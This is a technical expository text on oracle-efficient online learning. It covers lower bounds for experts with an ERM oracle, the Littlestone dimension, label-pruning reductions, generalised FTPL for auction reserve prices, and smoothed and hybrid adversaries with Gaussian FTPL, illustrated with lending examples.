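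The algorithm keeps track of the *leaders*, the experts that have been best at some point so far. If there are at most $\sqrt N$ of them, a version of multiplicative weights restricted to recent leaders has low regret and takes very few steps per round. If there are more, a random sample of somewhat more than $\sqrt N$ experts will probably include one of the last $\sqrt N$ leaders. The algorithm competes with the sample until that expert takes the lead, and from then on there are few enough leaders to track. The saving over Hedge is only asymptotic. Hazan and Koren bound the average regret after $T$ rounds by $40N^{1/4}\log(NT)/\sqrt T$, which for $N=10^{12}$ falls to 0.1 after about $6\times10^{14}$ rounds. Hedge needs about 6,100 rounds of $10^{12}$ weight updates each, or about $6\times10^{15}$ updates in total. This is about ten times the other algorithm's total if we ignore the logarithmic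 factors in the number of steps it takes per round.

### Why the oracle's answers are useless

The lower bound uses an instance in which good experts are hidden. Let $N=n^2$, divide the experts into $n$ blocks of $n$, and choose one good expert at random in each block. The adversary's actions carry the same numbers as the experts. The loss $\ell(x,y)$ is 0 if $x$ and $y$ are both good and $x\ge y$, and 1 otherwise. The adversary plays the good numbers in increasing order. With nine experts, of which 2, 6 and 7 are good, the game looks like this:

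| Round | Adversary's action | Experts with no loss | A correct answer from the oracle afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2, 6, 7 | 2 |
| 2 | 6 | 6, 7 | 6 |
| 3 | 7 | 7 | 7 |

Expert 7 never loses, so the learner should find it early. After round 1, the learner can ask the oracle for the best expert so far. Experts 2, 6 and 7 are tied, so the oracle may return expert 2, which the learner has just seen and which loses in every later round.

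The same thing happens with any query. If the learner's list contains good actions, the largest of them is a correct answer. If it contains none, every expert loses on everything in it, and any answer is correct. The oracle can therefore always answer with a number the learner has already listed, and the learner could have found that number without the oracle by looking up the losses of the listed experts.

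The learner can therefore find a good expert only by searching. If it examines an average of $m$ experts in a block, it finds the good one in time with probability at most $2m/n$. To keep its expected average regret below $1/2$, it must find at least one good expert in time with probability at least $1/2$, so it must examine at least $n/4=\sqrt N/4$ experts on average, which is 250,000 when $N=10^{12}$. Hazan and Koren adapt the construction to binary classification, so the bound also applies to learners with an ERM oracle.

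They derive a similar bound for continuous decisions. If the losses are functions on a $d$-dimensional cube that change slowly but need not be convex, achieving low regret can take about $2^{d/2}$ steps, even with an oracle that minimises any weighted sum of them. Suggala and Netrapalli's version of FTPL avoids this bound by assuming a stronger oracle.

### Games and cryptography

The same bounds hold for zero-sum games with $N$ options on each side and a best-response oracle for each player. The players can reach an approximate equilibrium in $\tilde O(\sqrt N/\varepsilon^2)$ steps, and about $\sqrt N$ steps are necessary to come within $1/4$ of the game's value. (In the lender's game with ten regions, one player had only ten options.)

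The proof uses a landscape with a single peak. Each corner of a high-dimensional cube has a height, and every corner except the peak has a higher neighbour. Each player names a corner. The row player loses 1 if the column player's corner is strictly higher and 0 otherwise. If both name the peak, however, the loss is $1/4$ if the peak's height is even and $3/4$ if it is odd. This last loss is the value of the game, so estimating the value means finding out whether the peak's height is even or odd. Against a mixture of corners below the peak, any corner higher than all of them is a best response. The oracle can therefore return the highest of their neighbours, which is no more useful than climbing one step at a time. David Aldous showed in 1983 that some landscapes of this kind take about $\sqrt N$ queries to solve, up to logarithmic factors, and Scott Aaronson later sharpened the bound.

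These lower bounds apply to learners that treat the losses as a black box. They do not identify an explicit class that remains hard to learn online when the algorithm can examine the class's definition. Hazan and Koren recount that Avrim Blum found such a class in 1990. Under certain cryptographic assumptions, polynomial-time algorithms can learn Blum's class from independent examples but not online. The offline learner may output a rule from outside the class, so it is not quite an ERM oracle.

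### The Littlestone dimension

A bound of $\sqrt N$ is no help when the class is infinite. The lender's class of halfspaces, for instance, is infinite, although its VC dimension is finite. The relevant measure for online learning is the *Littlestone dimension*. Suppose an adversary names a point, waits for the learner's prediction and then reveals the opposite label. In the realisable case, the adversary may do this only while some hypothesis in the class fits all the labels revealed so far.

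We can draw the adversary's plan as a complete binary tree. Each internal node holds a point, and its two branches correspond to the labels 0 and 1. A class *shatters* the tree if, for every path from the root to a leaf, some hypothesis gives each point on the path the label of the branch that the path follows. The Littlestone dimension $d$ is the depth of the deepest tree that the class shatters. A shattered tree of depth $d$ has $2^d$ leaves, each of which needs a different hypothesis, so a class of $N$ hypotheses has a Littlestone dimension of at most $\log_2N$.

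Suppose the lender uses only a credit score from 1 to 1,000 and approves everyone whose score reaches some threshold. The adversary can always ask about the middle of the remaining uncertain range. Since $2^9\le1{,}000<2^{10}$, this forces nine mistakes, and the Littlestone dimension is 9. If the lender instead uses income, which can be any real number, the adversary can halve the range forever, so the dimension is infinite. The VC dimension is 1 in both cases, because no threshold approves the lower of two values and refuses the higher. A few hundred independent records are therefore enough to learn a good income threshold, but an adversary can make the online learner wrong in every round. Halfspaces include these thresholds, so they also have infinite Littlestone dimension, and no oracle can make them learnable online unless we restrict how the adversary picks borrowers.

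Nick Littlestone proved in 1988 that the best possible mistake bound on realisable data is exactly the Littlestone dimension $d$. The *Standard Optimal Algorithm* (SOA) achieves it. It keeps every hypothesis that fits the labels so far and divides them into those that label the new point 0 and those that label it 1. It then predicts the label whose group has the larger dimension. The two groups cannot both have dimension $d$, because joining their trees under the new point would then give a tree of depth $d+1$. Each mistake therefore leaves a group of smaller dimension, so the SOA makes at most $d$ mistakes.

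The difficulty is computing these dimensions. *Simple online learning with consistent oracle* (Kozachinskiy and Steifer, 2023) reviews the evidence. Even when a finite class is given as a complete table with $n$ entries, computing its Littlestone dimension takes about $n^{\log n}$ time under standard assumptions. Some infinite classes, specified by a list of programs, have a finite dimension but no computable SOA. In both settings, finding a hypothesis that fits a realisable data set is much easier, since the learner can try the rows of the table or the programs one by one.

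### What an ERM oracle can do

*Online Learning and Solving Infinite Games with an ERM Oracle* (Assos, Attias and colleagues, 2023) gave the first online learner for general classes that uses only such a fitting subroutine. On realisable data it makes at most $C^d$ mistakes, for an unspecified constant $C$. Kozachinskiy and Steifer obtained $O(256^d)$ with a simpler method. Their learner stores only the examples it got wrong. After each mistake it calls the oracle for a hypothesis that fits all the stored examples, and it predicts by a majority vote among some of the hypotheses collected so far. When the vote is wrong on a point, at least half the voting hypotheses gave it the wrong label, while every hypothesis the oracle returns later must give it the right one, so the point separates those old hypotheses from the new ones. Repeated separations build up a shattered tree, whose depth cannot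 exceed $d$ in a class of dimension $d$.

These bounds are very large. For the credit-score thresholds, the bound is $256^9$, or about $5\times10^{21}$. A learner that plays whatever hypothesis the oracle returns makes fewer than 1,000 mistakes, because each mistake eliminates at least one threshold.

Kozachinskiy and Steifer also show that if a learner queries the oracle only on labels already revealed, its worst-case number of mistakes must grow exponentially with the Littlestone dimension $d$. The adversary presents $2^{d+1}-1$ different points, contradicts every prediction, and answers each query with any function that fits the labels so far. The learner is wrong every time, but it sees at most $2^{d+1}-1$ functions. A set of that size has Littlestone dimension at most $d$, so all the answers could have come from a class of dimension $d$. A more careful argument raises the lower bound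 to $3^d$, so the best base is between 3 and 256.

A learner cannot do better by querying the oracle on invented data, as Attias, Hanneke and Ramaswami (2025) showed in *Tradeoffs between Mistakes and ERM Oracle Calls*. They allow a full ERM oracle, which accepts any data set with any labels, and let the learner randomise and make any finite number of calls. The learner still makes on the order of $2^d$ mistakes on some class of dimension $d$. The class consists of thresholds on $2^d$ points in an order that the learner does not know. A learner who knew the order could find the threshold by repeated halving, with at most $d$ mistakes. Without it, the learner would have to query the oracle about points that have not yet appeared. Random real numbers determine where those points lie, so finitely many guesses hit them with probability zero, and each prediction is no better than a coin toss.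 In the agnostic case, they also prove that regret is at least of order $\sqrt{T2^d}$, compared with $\sqrt{Td}$ for a learner who knows the class.

In these proofs, the learner knows nothing about the class except its dimension. Knowing more about the class can help a lot, as the conjunctions from the first section show. Suppose the lender strikes out conditions online, with 100 attributes and so 200 conditions. The first mistake removes 100 conditions and each later one removes at least one more, so the lender makes at most 101 mistakes on realisable data. This method relies on the form of the rules, which an oracle does not reveal.

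Assos and colleagues argue that their worst-case bounds are also too pessimistic in practice. Their method for infinite games resembles the *double oracle* algorithms that researchers use to solve very large games. Each player keeps a short list of actions, computes a near-equilibrium of the small game on the two lists, and calls its best-response oracle to find an action to add. Assos and colleagues prove that a version of this procedure converges when the game has a finite Littlestone dimension. Their bound on the number of iterations is exponential in the dimension, but they report that such algorithms often finish much sooner.

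### Pruning impossible labellings

In the agnostic case, the ERM-based methods had a further drawback because they relied on a reduction that Ben-David, Pál and Shalev-Shwartz published in 2009. The reduction starts with a base learner that makes at most $M$ mistakes on realisable data. If this learner received the labels assigned by $h^*$, the best hypothesis in hindsight, it would be wrong in at most $M$ rounds. Nobody knows in advance which rounds these are, so the reduction creates an expert for every set of at most $M$ rounds. Each expert runs its own copy of the base learner, reverses the copy's predictions in the rounds in its set, and gives the resulting labels back to the copy as if they were true. One expert's predictions match those of $h^*$ in every round, and Hedge run over all the experts has regret of order $\sqrt{TM\log T}$.

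There are about $T^M$ such experts. Since $M$ is itself exponential in $d$ for an ERM-based learner, the number of oracle calls grows as $T^{2^{O(d)}}$. In *Regret-Oracle Complexity Tradeoffs in Agnostic Online Learning*, Attias, Hanneke and Ramaswami (2026) reduce it to $O(T^{d_{\mathrm{VC}}+1})$, where $d_{\mathrm{VC}}$ is the VC dimension. They do so by noticing that most of these experts produce labels that no hypothesis in the class could produce. Their algorithm keeps a set of label sequences, which at first contains only the empty sequence. In round $t$ it does the following:

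1. Receive the point $x_t$ and extend every sequence in the set in two ways, with a 0 and with a 1.
2. Ask the oracle, for each extended sequence, whether some hypothesis gives $x_1,\dots,x_t$ those labels. Discard the sequence if none does.
3. Count the rounds in which the sequence disagrees with a base learner trained on it. Discard the sequence if this count, $k$, exceeds $M$.
4. Give each remaining sequence the weight $e^{-\eta L}\sum_{j=0}^{M-k}\binom{T-t}{j}$, where $L$ is the number of past labels it got wrong and $\eta$ is a learning rate. The sum counts the experts of the old reduction that could still continue this sequence.
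5. Predict 1 with probability equal to the share of the total weight on sequences that end in 1.
6. Observe the true label and update each sequence's $L$.

The labels of $h^*$ are kept in every round, because $h^*$ realises them and the base learner disagrees with them at most $M$ times. Discarding other sequences only removes their weight, so Hedge's analysis still applies, and the regret is at most $\sqrt{\tfrac12TM\ln(eT/M)}$. By *Sauer's lemma*, a class of VC dimension $d_{\mathrm{VC}}$ can label $t$ points in at most $\sum_{i=0}^{d_{\mathrm{VC}}}\binom ti$ ways, so the number of sequences is small.

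For 1,000 loans and the credit-score thresholds, the SOA is easy to run and $M=9$. The old reduction would need more than $10^{21}$ experts. Thresholds can label $t$ scores in at most $t+1$ ways, so the new algorithm keeps at most 1,001 sequences and makes about a million calls, with the same regret bound of about 160 mistakes. The exponent still matters, because with a VC dimension of 10 the bound on calls over 1,000 rounds is about $5\times10^{25}$. Pruning also leaves the regret unchanged, so with an ERM-based learner the regret bound is still exponential in $d$.

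A learner can make fewer calls in exchange for more regret. If it updates its set of sequences only in a random sample of about $T^c$ rounds, with $c$ between 0 and 1, it needs $O(T^{1+c\,d_{\mathrm{VC}}})$ calls and its regret grows roughly as $T^{1-c/2}$.

Attias and colleagues also prove that very few calls are not enough. Even for some classes of VC and Littlestone dimension 1, a learner that makes at most $Q$ calls to a full ERM oracle has expected regret of at least

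$$\frac{T}{2(Q+1)}-\frac Q2 .$$

The proof divides the points into infinitely many groups and splits each group into two blocks by tossing a coin for every point. Each hypothesis labels one block 1 and everything else 0. The adversary presents new points from one group, labelling one of its blocks 1 and the other 0. It moves to an unused group as soon as the learner calls the oracle, so what the learner finds out about the old group is useless. In each round where the learner does not call the oracle before predicting, it is wrong with probability 1/2, so it makes at least $(T-Q)/2$ mistakes on average. The adversary uses at most $Q+1$ groups, and about half of all labels are 1. The hypothesis that picks out the positive block of the group with the most 1s gets at least a fraction $1/(Q+1)$ of the 1s right and makes no mistakes on the 0s. Subtracting its loss from the learner's gives the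 bound.

With a million rounds, the regret is at least 4,900 if the learner makes 100 calls, but the bound is negative if it makes 1,000. Regret is thus at least of order $T/Q$ when $Q$ is much smaller than $\sqrt T$, but the theorem gives no useful lower bound for a learner that calls the oracle once per round, as FTPL does. Nobody knows how many calls are necessary for regret of order $\sqrt T$.

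### Yes-or-no oracles

The pruning algorithm uses a *weak consistency oracle*, which takes a labelled data set and returns only whether some hypothesis fits it, not the hypothesis itself. Daskalakis and Golowich (2024), in *Is Efficient PAC Learning Possible with an Oracle*, showed that such answers are also enough for learning from independent, realisable data. Their learner makes polynomially many oracle calls and needs about $d_{\mathrm{VC}}^3$ examples, up to logarithmic factors and the dependence on accuracy, whereas a learner with a full ERM oracle needs about $d_{\mathrm{VC}}$. It is not known whether the extra examples are necessary.

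To label a new point, the learner adds it to the data once with label 0 and once with label 1. If the oracle rejects one of the two data sets, the other label must be right. If it accepts both, the learner takes a random walk from each, reversing one randomly chosen label at a time until the oracle rejects the result. The learner then guesses at random, slightly favouring the label whose walks last longer. With $m$ examples, this beats a coin toss by only about $1/(m\log m)$ on average, but boosting, a standard way of combining many weak predictors, turns this weak predictor into an accurate one. Yes-or-no answers are not enough for an efficient agnostic learner of this kind, because even estimating the smallest possible error can take many oracle calls. The oracle must instead report that error, though it need not return the hypothesis that achieves it.

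These weaker oracles can be easier to build. Under standard assumptions, Daskalakis and Golowich construct a class for which a polynomial-time algorithm can decide whether a fitting hypothesis exists, but no polynomial-time algorithm can find one. They also show that, even with independent data, some learnable classes with an unbounded number of possible labels cannot be learned with any finite number of calls to a full ERM oracle.

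In online learning, the two kinds of oracle differ little. Attias and colleagues show that the existing ERM-based learners can run on yes-or-no answers, with the same number of mistakes and about $T$ times as many calls. The learner represents a hypothesis by its labels on the points seen so far. When a new point arrives, the learner asks the oracle whether some hypothesis fits those labels and gives the new point a 0. If the answer is yes, it adds a 0 to the list, and otherwise it adds a 1.

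Knowing which points are coming matters much more. Attias and colleagues show that if the learner has all $T$ points before the first round, but not their labels, it can find every labelling that the class allows on them with $O(T^{d_{\mathrm{VC}}+1})$ yes-or-no questions. The learner can then run the SOA on these labellings and make at most $d$ mistakes on realisable data. The exponential number of mistakes therefore comes from the adversary's freedom to choose points that the learner could not have asked about. Assumptions that limit this freedom can make online learning with an oracle efficient again.

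## Restricted adversaries: auctions, smoothed data and random inputs

The $\sqrt N$ lower bound applies to a learner that knows nothing about how its options differ and faces an adversary that can choose anything. Many learners know more or face a weaker adversary. Before any bid arrives, an auctioneer can work out how two price lists would differ in revenue, and a lender's next applicant tends to resemble earlier ones. Either advantage can make online learning oracle-efficient.

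### Reserve prices

Suppose an auctioneer sells advertising slots, one at a time, to the same 20 bidders. The auctioneer sets each bidder a personal reserve price of £1, £2, £3 or £4, and no bid exceeds £4. Anyone who bids below their reserve drops out. The highest remaining bidder wins and pays the second-highest remaining bid or their reserve, whichever is larger. There are $4^{20}$, or about $10^{12}$, ways to set the reserves. The bids can change in any way from one auction to the next, and the auctioneer wants to earn nearly as much as the best fixed reserves would have. The oracle takes a weighted list of auctions and returns the reserves that would have raised the most money.

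Revenue is not linear in the reserves, so ordinary FTPL would need a separate random number for each of the $10^{12}$ options. *Oracle-Efficient Online Learning and Auction Design* (Dudík, Haghtalab and colleagues, 2017) introduced *generalised FTPL*, which shares a few random numbers among all the options. It uses a matrix $\Gamma$ with one row for each option $x$ and a small number $k$ of columns. The algorithm draws random numbers $\alpha_1,\dots,\alpha_k$ and adds $\sum_j\alpha_j\Gamma(x,j)$ to the past revenue of option $x$. Any two rows must differ clearly, so that any two options receive different noise. The learner must also be able to produce each column's noise by adding invented data to the oracle's input, because the oracle accepts only data.

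The auctioneer can meet both conditions by writing each reserve as two bits:

| Reserve | First bit | Revenue from invented bids | Second bit | Revenue from invented bids |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £1 | 0 | £2 | 0 | £3 |
| £2 | 0 | £2 | 1 | £4 |
| £3 | 1 | £3 | 0 | £3 |
| £4 | 1 | £3 | 1 | £4 |

To produce the second bit, the auctioneer invents three auctions in which this bidder is alone, with bids of £1, £2 and £4 respectively. A lone bidder pays the reserve if the bid reaches it, so a reserve of £2 earns £2 twice, while a reserve of £3 earns £3 once. For the first bit, the invented bids are £1 with weight 1, £3 with weight ¼ and £4 with weight ¾. In both cases the revenue equals the bit plus a constant, which does not affect the choice of reserves. Multiplying the weights by $\alpha_j$ gives the required noise. Twenty bidders have 40 bits in total, so 40 random numbers are enough.

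With all the random numbers except $\alpha_j$ fixed, the oracle chooses reserves with bit $j$ equal to 1 once $\alpha_j$ exceeds a threshold. This threshold is the best noisy total among reserves with a 0 in that position minus the best among those with a 1. One more auction raises each total by between £0 and £4, so it moves the threshold by at most £4. If $\alpha_j$ is uniform between 0 and $1/\varepsilon$, it lies between the old and new thresholds with probability at most $4\varepsilon$. The chosen reserves change only if at least one of the 40 bits changes, which has probability at most $160\varepsilon$, and a change costs at most £4. As in ordinary FTPL, an imaginary auctioneer who knew the next bids in advance would have regret only from the noise, at most $40/\varepsilon$. The expected regret is therefore at most $640\varepsilon T+40/\varepsilon$, or $320\sqrt T$ pounds for the best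 $\varepsilon$. After about ten million auctions, this is 10p per auction. Hedge's bound is about a tenth as large, but Hedge would have to update $10^{12}$ weights after every auction.

The same method works for some of the lender's rules, such as conjunctions of conditions drawn from a list of 100, without negations. It uses 100 invented borrowers, where the $i$th borrower fails only condition $i$. A rule approves the $i$th borrower exactly when it does not include condition $i$, so any two different rules disagree on at least one of these borrowers. The same calculation gives a regret of at most $200\sqrt T$, which beats the trivial bound of $T$ after 40,000 loans. The bound for ordinary FTPL needed about $5\times10^{30}$ loans to do so.

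If the lender allows negations, no small set of borrowers can separate all the rules. A conjunction that fixes all 100 attributes approves just one possible borrower. Two such rules differ only on the two borrowers they approve, so a set that separates every pair of rules must contain every possible borrower except perhaps one. No finite set can separate all halfspaces over the real numbers. For classes like these, the learner needs to know something about the inputs.

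### Hints about future inputs

In *transductive* online learning, the learner sees all $T$ inputs before the first round, but not their labels. Sham Kakade and Adam Kalai gave an oracle-efficient algorithm for this setting in 2005, with regret of order $d^{1/2}T^{3/4}$ for a class of VC dimension $d$. *Oracle-Efficient Online Learning for Beyond Worst-Case Adversaries* (Haghtalab, Han and colleagues, 2022) weakened the assumption that the learner knows the exact inputs. The learner instead starts with $K$ candidate inputs for each round, and the adversary must pick one of them. For example, a lender might have ten people on each day's appointment list and know that only one will turn up.

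Write the two labels as $+1$ and $-1$. In round $t$, the learner does the following:

1. Give every candidate for the later rounds a random label by tossing a coin.
2. Add two copies of these labelled candidates to the real history. (This sets the right scale.)
3. Call the oracle once with the current input $x_t$ labelled $-1$ and once with it labelled $+1$.
4. Subtract the second minimum loss from the first. The result, $v$, lies between $-1$ and $1$. Predict $+1$ with probability $(1+v)/2$.

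The coin tosses stand in for the labels that the adversary has yet to choose. The proof follows the quantity

$$R_t=\mathbb E\max_{h\in\mathcal H}\Big\{\sum_{z}\epsilon_z h(z)-\sum_{s\le t}\mathbf 1[h(x_s)\ne y_s]\Big\},$$

where $z$ runs over the candidates for rounds after $t$ and each $\epsilon_z$ is a random sign. Haghtalab and colleagues show that the learner's expected loss in round $t$ plus $R_t$ is at most $R_{t-1}$, whatever label the adversary picks. At the end no candidates remain, and $R_T$ is minus the loss of the best hypothesis. Adding up the rounds shows that the expected regret is at most $R_0$, which measures how well the class can fit random labels on all $KT$ candidates. For VC dimension $d$, this is of order $\sqrt{dKT}$.

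The proof still holds when some candidates never turn up, because removing a point can only lower the quantity inside the expectation on average. But the extra candidates increase the regret bound. With ten candidates a day, it is about 3.2 times the bound for a lender who knows exactly who is coming. An inefficient learner can reduce the dependence on $K$ to $\sqrt{\log K}$.

### Smoothed adversaries

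A lender rarely has a list of future applicants but may know roughly what the population looks like. In *smoothed* online learning, the adversary chooses a probability distribution $p_t$ for each input, and nature draws the input from it. The adversary's choice must satisfy

$$p_t(A)\le\frac{\mu(A)}{\sigma}\quad\text{for every set }A,$$

where $\mu$ is a fixed *base distribution* and $\sigma$ lies between 0 and 1. If $\sigma=1$, the inputs are independent draws from $\mu$. As $\sigma$ falls, the adversary gains freedom. The labels are unrestricted throughout. Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng introduced smoothed analysis to explain why the simplex algorithm for linear programming is fast in practice despite its poor worst case.

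Suppose $\mu$ spreads incomes evenly from £0 to £100,000 and $\sigma=0.01$. The adversary must spread each applicant's income over at least £1,000. An adversary who keeps choosing incomes around the middle of the uncertain range can halve that range only about seven times before it is narrower than £1,000, and later applicants will increasingly fall outside it. In general, the best possible regret is of order $\sqrt{dT\log(1/\sigma)}$, up to logarithmic factors in $T$, where $d$ is the VC dimension. Halfspaces are therefore learnable again, even though their Littlestone dimension is infinite. The algorithm that achieves this bound runs Hedge over a finite approximation of the class, and the approximation can be exponentially large in $d$.

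Block, Dagan and colleagues (2022), in *Smoothed Online Learning is as Easy as Statistical Learning*, give a short proof that links smoothed adversaries to hints. Suppose we draw $k$ points from $\mu$, keep each point $z$ with probability $\sigma p_t(z)/\mu(z)$, which is at most 1 by smoothness, and then choose one of the kept points at random. The chosen point has exactly the distribution $p_t$, and the procedure fails only if no point is kept, which happens with probability $(1-\sigma)^k$. With $\sigma=0.01$ and 100,000 rounds, about 1,600 draws per round keep the chance of any failure below 1%. We can therefore treat the adversary's inputs as selections from random lists of candidates. A learner who can sample from $\mu$ can generate such lists and run the algorithm for hints, with regret of order $\sqrt{dT/\sigma}$ up to logarithmic factors.

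For binary labels, Haghtalab and colleagues improved this to $\sqrt{dT/\sqrt\sigma}$ with a version of FTPL that makes one oracle call per round. In each round, the learner draws about $n=T/\sqrt\sigma$ invented inputs from $\mu$, labels them at random, adds them to the history and plays the hypothesis that the ERM oracle returns. The exact number of invented inputs follows a Poisson distribution, so the counts at different inputs are independent, which helps to hide each new real example among the invented ones. More invented data makes the learner more stable, but fitting the random labels adds about $\sqrt{dn}$ to the regret. Instability adds about $T\sqrt{d/(n\sigma)}$, and the two terms are equal when $n=T/\sqrt\sigma$.

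Block and colleagues independently developed an FTPL algorithm that draws points from $\mu$ and gives them Gaussian weights. Its regret for binary labels is of order $\sqrt{dT\log T/\sigma}$, and a version with a second layer of noise also handles real-valued predictions. If the oracle is imperfect and each call only comes within $\zeta$ of the lowest noisy total loss, the regret bound grows by $\zeta T$. This requirement is strict because $\zeta$ is an error in the total loss over the whole history. To keep the added regret per round below 0.05, the oracle's total must be within one twentieth of a single mistake of the lowest, even after 100,000 loans.

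These algorithms also give the oracle unusual data. For example, with $\sigma=0.01$ and $T=100{,}000$, Haghtalab and colleagues' learner mixes about a million randomly labelled borrowers with at most 100,000 real ones.

### The price of efficiency

The efficient algorithms' regret bounds depend on a power of $1/\sigma$, while the best possible regret depends on $\log(1/\sigma)$. For $d=1$, 100,000 rounds and $\sigma=0.01$, ignoring constants and other logarithmic factors, the best possible regret is about 680 and the bound for Haghtalab and colleagues' FTPL is 1,000. At $\sigma=10^{-12}$, the best possible regret rises only to about 1,700, but the FTPL bound exceeds the number of rounds and so guarantees nothing.

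Both groups proved that much of this gap is unavoidable for learners that choose a hypothesis before they see the input. On a domain with $1/\sigma$ points and a uniform base distribution $\mu$, every point has probability $\sigma$, so every distribution is $\sigma$-smooth and smoothness does not restrict the adversary. Block and colleagues adapted Hazan and Koren's construction to show that such a learner needs about $1/\sqrt\sigma$ steps in total to guarantee regret below $T/200$, even for classes of at most $1/\sigma$ hypotheses. If $\sigma$ is exponentially small, an inefficient learner can do well after a moderate number of rounds, while an oracle-efficient one needs exponentially many. Haghtalab and colleagues conjecture that $\sigma^{-1/4}$, the factor in their regret bound, is the best that any efficient algorithm can achieve.

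The same observation is also useful when the domain is small. Any adversary on a finite domain $\mathcal X$ is $1/|\mathcal X|$-smooth, so Haghtalab and colleagues obtain regret of order $\sqrt{T\sqrt{d|\mathcal X|}}$ without restricting the adversary. For credit-score thresholds with 1,000 possible scores, this bound is about 180 over 1,000 loans, ignoring constants, and the algorithm makes one oracle call per loan. The pruning algorithm from the previous section had a similar bound but needed about a million calls.

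### An unknown population

Sampling from $\mu$ requires a model of the population, which the lender may not have. Block and colleagues show that without knowledge of $\mu$, no regret bound can depend only on $\log(1/\sigma)$. Suppose an adversary repeatedly halves the range of incomes where the threshold could still lie, and tosses a coin for each label. Afterwards, take $\mu$ to be uniform on the $T$ incomes that came up. If $T\le1/\sigma$, the adversary was $\sigma$-smooth with respect to this $\mu$. The learner was wrong half the time on average, while some threshold made no mistakes, so the expected regret is $T/2$.

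The case $\sigma=1$ is easier because past applicants are samples from $\mu$. Alessandro Lazaric and Rémi Munos introduced this *hybrid* setting in 2009. Inputs are drawn independently from an unknown distribution, while an adversary chooses each label after seeing the input and all earlier rounds. A bank might face this if the same kinds of people keep applying but a changing economy determines who repays. Lazaric and Munos showed that regret of about $\sqrt{dT}$ is possible, but left open whether an efficient algorithm could achieve it.

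Wu and colleagues gave the first oracle-efficient algorithm for the hybrid setting in 2024. Its regret is of order $d^{1/2}T^{3/4}$, up to logarithmic factors, and falls to order $\sqrt T$ if the adversary fixes its labelling functions before seeing any inputs. In *Oracle-efficient Hybrid Learning with Constrained Adversaries*, Okoroafor, Kleinberg and Kim (2026) reached the $\sqrt T$ rate against an adaptive adversary who must choose each round's labelling function from a known class $\mathcal R$. The learner sees the whole function after each round and can apply it to all past inputs to estimate how each hypothesis would have done on average.

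For binary labels, the algorithm's regret is of order $\sqrt{d^*T}+\sqrt{dT}$ up to logarithmic factors, where $d^*$ is the VC dimension of the patterns of mistakes that pairs from $\mathcal H$ and $\mathcal R$ can produce. If $\mathcal R$ contains every function, $d^*$ can be infinite, which makes the bound useless. The algorithm makes on the order of $T^2$ oracle calls, or about $10^{10}$ for 100,000 loans. It also applies to some large zero-sum games. If both players choose functions and the payoff depends only on their values at a random input, the algorithm efficiently finds an approximate equilibrium, which no algorithm can do efficiently for arbitrary games.

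### Gaussian noise on past inputs

Two papers in autumn 2026 removed the restriction on labels with essentially the same algorithm. *Gaussian FTPL* invents no inputs and puts noise on the ones it has already seen. Let $h(x)$ be 0 or 1, and let $c$ set the scale of the noise. In round $t$, the learner does the following:

1. Draw a fresh standard normal number $G_{t,s}$ for each past round $s<t$.
2. Call the ERM oracle once to find
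$$h_t\in\arg\min_{h\in\mathcal H}\sum_{s<t}\Big(\mathbf 1[h(x_s)\neq y_s]-c\,G_{t,s}\,h(x_s)\Big).$$
3. Predict $h_t(x_t)$, then observe $y_t$.

The noise changes the weights and sometimes the labels of past examples. With $c=1$, the oracle might receive the following data:

| Borrower's outcome | Noise $G$ | Label for the oracle | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| repaid (1) | 0.4 | 1 | 1.4 |
| repaid (1) | −1.7 | 0 | 0.7 |
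| defaulted (0) | 0.6 | 0 | 0.4 |
| defaulted (0) | 1.3 | 1 | 0.3 |

*Oracle-Efficient Online Classification with Stochastic Inputs and Adversarial Outputs*, by Buzaglo and Hazan, settles Lazaric and Munos's question for independent inputs. With $c=4\sqrt{\ln T}$, the expected regret is of order $\sqrt{T\log N}\,\log^2T$ for $N$ hypotheses, and $\sqrt{dT}$ up to logarithmic factors for VC dimension $d$. Apart from logarithms, this is the best possible rate. But the logarithms are not negligible. For 100,000 rounds, $(\ln T)^2$ is about 130, while the factor of $T^{1/4}$ saved over Wu and colleagues' bound is about 18. The noise is also heavy. At this horizon, $c$ is about 13.6 and 47% of the past labels the oracle receives are reversed, compared with 16% if $c$ were 1.

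Buzaglo and Hazan's proof uses *near-leaders*, which are hypotheses whose noisy total loss is close to the lowest. If all the near-leaders agree about the current applicant, one more round of loss and noise is unlikely to change FTPL's prediction for that applicant. They therefore bound the regret by the probability that the near-leaders disagree about a new applicant, summed over the rounds.

Buzaglo and Hazan first count such disagreements among the $n$ past applicants. The near-leaders disagree about a past applicant only if that applicant's noise falls close to a threshold determined by the rest of the data. They use the symmetry of the Gaussian distribution to relate the expected count to how well the class can fit random signs. With $N$ hypotheses, the expected count is at most of order $\sqrt{n\log N}$, a fraction $\sqrt{\log N/n}$ of all past applicants.

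The same fraction should apply to a new applicant, who comes from the same distribution, but this is hard to prove because the near-leaders depend on the past applicants, partly through labels that the adversary chose after seeing those applicants. Buzaglo and Hazan therefore look at past applicants about whom the near-leaders agree, but whose noise pushes against the leader's prediction so strongly that no label could have outweighed it. Departing from the leader on these applicants could only lower a hypothesis's noisy total, so the data on the other applicants are enough to determine which hypotheses are near-leaders. The applicants left out can therefore serve almost as a fresh test sample. If the near-leaders disagreed about a large share of the population, they would be very unlikely to agree about everyone in this sample. Summing $\sqrt{\log N/n}$ over the rounds gives the $\sqrt{T\log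 N}$ in the bound, and the remaining steps contribute the logarithmic factors.

Voitovych, Block and colleagues (2026), in *Oracle-Efficient and Parameter-Free Agnostic Smoothed Online Learning*, proved that the algorithm also works against smoothed adversaries with an unknown base distribution. They set $c=1$, so the learner does not need to know $\mu$, $\sigma$ or $T$. The expected regret is at most of order

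$$d\sqrt{\frac T\sigma}\,\log^2\frac{2T}\sigma .$$

The dependence on $T$ and $\sigma$ is the best possible up to logarithmic factors. When $T=1/\sigma$, the bound is no better than $T$, and the example with the incomes shows that this is unavoidable. The dependence on $d$ is too large by a factor of $\sqrt d$.

Buzaglo and Hazan's argument does not apply directly, because smoothed inputs can depend on one another in complicated ways, and the regions where near-leaders disagree can form a class of infinite VC dimension even when $\mathcal H$ has VC dimension 1. Voitovych and colleagues instead compare FTPL with a hypothetical learner that runs exponential weights over a finite approximation of $\mathcal H$, using the same noisy losses. This learner is used only in the analysis, so it does not matter that it is slow.

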